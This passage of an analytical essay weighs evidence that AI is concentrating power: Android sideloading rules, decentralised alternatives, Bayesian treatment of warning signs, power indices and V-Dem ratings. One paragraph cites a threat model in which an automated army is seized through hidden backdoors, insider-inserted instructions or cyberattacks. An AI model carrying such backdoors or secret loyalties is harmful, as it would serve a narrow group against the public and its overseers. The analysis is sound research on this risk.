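Opponents running a campaign called Keep Android Open say developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, list all their apps and submit evidence that they hold their apps' private signing keys. Volunteers who write free software may mind losing their anonymity more than paying the fee. Someone who develops an app for protesters would have good reason not to send a passport to a company that governments can pressure.

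Google says the rules are for security. When it announced them, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in its own store. This comparison comes from a company that profits when people use its store, but fraud through fake apps is a real problem. Registration makes it harder for criminals to return quickly under another name after Google blocks their apps.

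There are several ways to opt out, although the campaign's website says there is "no opt-out". The main one, which Google calls the "advanced flow", requires the user to change a setting, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and then confirm the choice (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live*). People can also install an unregistered app from a computer. Apps already on the phone keep working, but updating them requires one of these methods.

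A 24-hour wait before installation makes sense as protection against fraud. Many scams depend on a caller who frightens the victim into installing something immediately, and the wait gives the victim time to ask a friend. It would also discourage many people who only wanted to try an unfamiliar app. If 700 of 1,000 interested people gave up, the developer would lose most of its potential users even though Google had not banned the app.

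F-Droid, the most popular store for free and open-source Android apps, has called the rules an existential threat. But in September it announced its store's biggest update in a decade, as Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*. It is too early to know how many developers and users F-Droid will lose because of the rules, which have applied in only four countries for about two months.

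Google's rule is weaker evidence of exclusion than Meta's ban. A competitor such as OpenAI can register and distribute its app as before, and a developer that refuses to register can still reach users willing to go through the advanced flow. But the rule gives Google a list of developers and a new way to block them. The case for deliberate exclusion would be much stronger if Google removed the advanced flow or refused to register a competing assistant or app store that had distributed no malware.

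### Alternatives that already work

Companies can only exclude competitors that exist, so it helps to know how many alternatives people have built. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, three case studies written by builders, and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards.

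The survey found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, which remain concentrated. It also concluded that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier, and that most of them are outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The centre is committed to decentralisation, which its co-founder Tony Douglas has called "a framework for building AI that reflects public values" in DCG's *Decentralized AI*, a page from an investor in the field. The people the centre interviewed and the builders who wrote the case studies also have reasons to be optimistic. Any bias matters more for claims about how good or widely used these systems are than for the claim that working systems exist, because a biased researcher can still point to a real one. PYMNTS's *Decentralization Emerges as a Test of Big Tech’s AI Power* describes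 the technology as early and its business models as untested, and warns that it may be unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong.

The two exceptions are the most credible part of the survey, since an advocate of decentralisation would presumably have preferred to report none. How serious they are depends on where power over AI comes from. A hospital that wants to analyse its records without sending them to a large company may never need a frontier model. But if the most power goes to whoever has the most capable systems, decentralised alternatives in other areas would do little to spread it. Technical limits and costs explain most of the gap in frontier training so far, and they would keep that training concentrated even if no company tried to shut others out.

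## How much the signs show when taken together

A law that burdens small developers, a police contract for facial recognition and a ban on rival chatbots might each make an observer slightly more suspicious that AI is concentrating power. How much suspicion the three justify together depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence or effects of the same cause.

### From one sign to three

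As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that power is concentrating in a country's AI industry. They then see a sign that has an 80% chance of appearing if power is concentrating and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.6:9, or a probability of about 15%.

The table extends the example to three signs of the same strength.

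| What the observer finds | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One sign | 1.6 | 15% |
| Three independent signs | 4.1 | 31% |
| Three signs with one shared cause | 1.6 | 15% |
| Two independent signs, with a third missing | 1.02 | 10% |
| All three missing, if independent | 0.06 | 0.7% |

Signs are independent here if, once an observer knows whether power is concentrating, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing another. The signs often aren't independent. Rivalry with China, for example, could lead the US government to restrict Chinese open-weight models, buy more surveillance AI and protect its largest developers. If the rivalry always produced all three or none, an observer who had seen one would learn nothing more from seeing the other two.

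Most real cases probably fall in between. If the first sign has already appeared, the second might have a 90% chance of following if power is concentrating and a 75% chance if it isn't. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so seeing it raises the probability that power is concentrating from 15% to 18%.

A missing sign is also evidence, and in this example it shifts the probability more than a sign that appears. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, enough to cancel out two signs that did appear. Lists of warning signs can therefore mislead if they leave out signs that their compilers looked for and didn't find. Suppose someone checks for 20 independent signs of this strength and finds ten. Readers who hear only about those ten would put the probability at 92%, while readers who hear about all 20 would put it at about 0.1%. Real signs are too closely connected to give such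 extreme results, but leaving out the missing ones would still mislead readers.

### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm is a sign that appears even though power isn't concentrating. If the sign in the example had a 75% chance of appearing anyway, instead of 50%, seeing it would raise the probability that power is concentrating only from 10% to about 11%. Spending on surveillance AI may be a similarly weak sign. Grey and Segerie point out that democratic governments have also significantly increased theirs, so higher spending alone does little to distinguish a government that is escaping control from one that isn't.

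Share prices can also cause false alarms, because investors' enthusiasm can double a company's value without giving it more control over its customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a comment that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, is fairly conclusive evidence that AI is centralising power. But the commenter also concedes that the rise may be a bubble.

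Power can also concentrate without any of the three signs appearing, so watching only for them could miss it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how someone might seize an automated army through a hidden backdoor, instructions inserted by an insider, or a cyberattack. None of these methods requires a new regulation, a surveillance contract or a restriction on open models. Very rapid economic growth could also concentrate wealth, even under rules that treated everyone equally.

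The absence of signs is less reassuring because power could be concentrated through hidden routes. Suppose two percentage points of the observer's original 10% are for hidden routes, which don't change each sign's ordinary 50% chance of appearing. If all three signs are missing, the total probability falls to 2.7%, rather than the 0.7% it would be without hidden routes, and hidden routes make up about four-fifths of that 2.7%. An observer who finds nothing should therefore put more of their remaining effort into looking for backdoors and secret loyalties.

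### Claims that nothing could refute

If someone calls strict AI regulation capture because it keeps out small firms, and also calls weak regulation capture because it lets large firms do as they please, their theory doesn't predict which one the government will choose. Either choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence for or against capture.

The remedy is to make the claim more specific. If the leading developers are using this law to keep out competitors, we would expect them to oppose exemptions for small firms. If they have stopped the regulator from doing its job, we would expect serious breaches to go unpunished. An observer can test these claims separately, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

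Loose definitions cause a similar problem, because an observer who expects a sign can usually find something that fits. In a study by Birhane and colleagues, annotators looked for mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles, and they initially had no label in common for 35 of the articles.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence against a claim. The table gives a possible example for each of the three signs.

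| Sign | Would support concentration | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that favour large firms | Small developers close or sell themselves after a rule takes effect, and the leaders oppose relief for them | Newcomers gain market share under the rule, while the leaders bear most of its cost |
| Surveillance AI | Purchases rise after protests, and officials use the systems against critics | Purchases don't respond to protests, and officials obey when a court orders them to delete data |
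| Resistance to open or decentralised AI | A government bans open models but allows equally dangerous closed ones | Open models catch up with the best closed ones, and rules treat equal dangers equally |

*AI-tocracy* reports that police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, which fits the middle column. None of the observations in the last column would be conclusive. For instance, newcomers might gain market share despite a rule meant to stop them. But someone who would dismiss every such observation isn't treating the sign as evidence.

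The V-Dem Institute rates the quality of democracy around the world. Staffan Lindberg of the institute said the 2026 midterms would be critical for the United States' rating, which would fall further if its election indicators also declined. If those indicators hold up, that will be evidence against a continuing decline.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Observers would need to infer less from laws and contracts if they could measure power directly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a way to do so. They treat power as a relation between two actors, because a company can have a great deal of power over a university and very little over a government. Drawing largely on the political scientist Robert Dahl, they would describe the power of actor A over actor B along six dimensions:

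- **Bases** are the resources A can use, such as money, data or compute.
- **Means** are the ways A uses them, such as funding research or passing a law.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions or beliefs that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability that B will take a particular action.
- **Cost to A** is what it costs A to exert this influence.
- **Cost to B** is what it costs B to go along with A, or to refuse.

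Suppose a cloud company wants a start-up to use its chips. Its bases are its data centres, its means is a discount, and the scope includes the start-up's choice of chips. If the discount raises the chance that the start-up chooses them from 30% to 80%, the degree is 50 percentage points. The cost to the cloud company is the discount, and the cost to the start-up might be the work of rewriting its software.

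The last dimension needs a clearer definition, because Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. These can have opposite implications. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it refused is less free than one that can refuse at little cost.

They start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. These form 12 pairs, counting A's power over B separately from B's power over A. With six dimensions for each pair, there are at least 72 things to measure. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies, a possibility they mention, would increase the total to 936.

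Kim and colleagues recommend choosing what to measure with the Delphi method, a survey of experts in several rounds. Experts from all four groups would first discuss whether the index was feasible, then answer questions about which actors, dimensions and data sources to include. After each round, the organisers would circulate an anonymous summary of the support for each idea, and the experts could revise their answers. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing.

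Anonymity matters because some of the experts would have power over others. A university researcher, for example, might not want to contradict a company that funds the university. Recruitment is also a weak point, because organisers who start with people they know may choose people who agree with them. Kim and colleagues would correct for this with a second round of recruitment.

Kim and colleagues reject a single number for an actor's total power. The dimensions have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to decide whether a large budget outweighs a cheap means of persuasion. The index would instead give a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors and a written report. This is more accurate but harder to use. They cite the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as an example of an influential index, and part of its appeal is that it is one number. They also don't want all disparities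 to disappear, since governments should have more power than companies over what the law says. A change in the index would therefore still need interpretation.

The index was only a proposal when the paper appeared in October 2025. The paper covers the first of ten recommended steps for building an index, and the expert survey, the choice of data and any scores were still to come.

### Narrower measures

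Other researchers have made more progress by measuring something narrower. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) describes an index of how far the people affected by AI can influence its design and use. A pilot scored AI providers on this index and checked how well different raters agreed. The index covers one side of the relationship between companies and the public.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth accounted for 80% of the relationships. Relationships were most concentrated in compute and hardware, followed by models. The researchers conclude that concentration has been rising even as the number of companies has grown.

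The evidence that concentration rose is mixed. After 2023, the share of ties held by the most connected tenth of companies rose, as did a standard measure of inequality. But the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index also rose, and a rise in that number normally means less concentration.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten companies have ten ties each, and then 90 newcomers arrive with one tie each. The top tenth used to be one company with 10% of the ties, and is now ten companies with 53%. But those ten companies used to have all the ties, so their combined share has fallen. The number of equal-sized companies that would give the same level of concentration rises from 10 to 33. Counting ties also gives a small partnership the same weight as a contract worth billions. The search started from 36 model developers, so it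 covers their relationships best.

### What Varieties of Democracy shows about expert ratings

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a useful comparison because it has spent years measuring democracy, which is as abstract as power. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, more than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to its ratings of 202 countries and territories, which go back to 1789.

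V-Dem mostly asks experts specific questions, such as how many major news outlets routinely criticise the government, and defines what each possible answer means. A typical rating combines the answers of six experts, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). A statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others and gives less weight to those who often disagree with the rest. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with each rating.

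Unlike Kim and colleagues, V-Dem produces single scores. Its Electoral Democracy Index combines five components: the right to vote, elected officials, free association, free expression and clean elections. The result depends heavily on how they are combined. If a country scores 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on free expression, the average is 0.74, but multiplying the five scores gives 0.07 because one low score greatly reduces the product. V-Dem takes the midpoint between an additive index and a multiplicative one, which in this simplified version is 0.40. An index of AI power that produced a single score would have to make a similar choice about how to combine its components.

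Random error in V-Dem's scores seems fairly small. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) estimates the reliability of changes in the electoral index at 0.90, so about a tenth of the variation is noise. This figure excludes lasting differences between countries and changes that affect the whole world at once, so it does not measure whether experts everywhere have become more pessimistic together. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that experts also disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries. The ratings are therefore least certain for many of the governments that critics of surveillance AI worry about most.

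The main objection to V-Dem is that its experts' ratings may reflect shared pessimism. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might be undermining democracy in subtler ways. They couldn't rule out a decline that only expert judgement would detect, but thought the evidence didn't justify claiming one.

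Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied on behalf of V-Dem. If pessimism were lowering the ratings, they would expect a fairly uniform decline. Between 2012 and 2022, however, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. They pointed out that objective indicators require judgement too. In one well-regarded dataset on elections, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average. But they conceded that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct for it.

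Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this bias in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts. About half were asked about democracy in the world before democracy in their own country, and the rest were asked in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), experts asked about the world first gave democracy at home an average rating of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated their country's restaurants lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant.

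The researchers take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood out of their judgements about their own subject. They may be right, but the two effects are too similar for the experiment to show that democracy ratings are immune. One question is also a much weaker influence than years of bad news. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for similar bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy and didn't find it, though they couldn't test the idea directly.

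This problem would be harder to solve for an index of AI power. Most V-Dem experts are scholars, whereas Kim and colleagues would recruit partly from the companies and governments that the index would describe. Those experts would choose the indicators, so a company could make itself look weaker, without falsifying any data, by persuading the other experts to leave out whatever it controls. Showing the experts one another's views could help them catch such attempts, but could also lead them all to the same mistake.

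### How the signs could reinforce one another

The three developments could also cause one another. A rule that drove out small AI developers would leave a government with fewer suppliers, and restrictions on open-weight models would leave customers with fewer alternatives to those suppliers. Surveillance contracts could then give the remaining suppliers money and data that their competitors lacked. If surveillance also made people afraid to organise, fewer would campaign to change the rules. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily AI models help people gain power over others, cites research on the general pattern, in which people with political power shape the institutions that preserve it.

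Rose Hadshar made a broader version of this argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours. She said that people who lose their economic importance are less able to resist a small group trying to seize power, and that people may not notice they need to resist if they can't tell what is true.

Some of these trends work against each other. Open-weight models weaken the companies that sell closed ones, but they also let a police force analyse citizens' records without any supplier's permission. A powerful company may obstruct a powerful government, as Anthropic tried to do. Candidates backed by the AI industry lost most of the competitive races in the 2026 midterms, so money does not automatically bring political power.

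When signs reinforce one another, the danger increases but each additional sign is weaker evidence. If restrictions on open models tend to lead to larger surveillance contracts, an observer who has already seen the restrictions should be less surprised by the contracts. The observer should worry more about their combined effect, but shouldn't count them as independent signs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains how such links affect risk. Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of happening and would each cost $100 billion. The expected total cost is $20 billion whether or not they are connected. But the chance that both happen is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. A society that could recover from either harm alone might not recover from both. If one harm also raises the other's overall chance above 10%, the expected total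 cost rises too.

### From concentration to catastrophe

Even conclusive evidence that power was concentrating wouldn't prove that a catastrophe would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts one must also explain how the concentrated power would become harmful and why courts, elections, competitors and other means of correction would fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely isn't necessarily safe, because widely spread AI may be harder to monitor and govern.

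Stead and Hobbs include the same steps in their definition of extreme concentration, which requires a small group to acquire power, use it to disempower most people, and entrench the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three independent signs have raised the probability of concentration to 31%. If a group that gains power has a 30% chance of disempowering most people, and that disempowerment has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, the probability of extreme concentration is 0.31 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 2%.

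This kind of multiplication can make a risk look too small because the steps are connected. A group with enough power to disempower most people may well have enough to stay in control, so 20% could be far too low for the last step. The calculation also leaves out any gradual process in which nobody decides to disempower anyone.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts, who ranked the centralisation of power among the five AI risks likely to do the most severe harm over the next five years. The survey measures what experts expect, and they may have based those expectations on the same ambiguous signs that everyone else sees.
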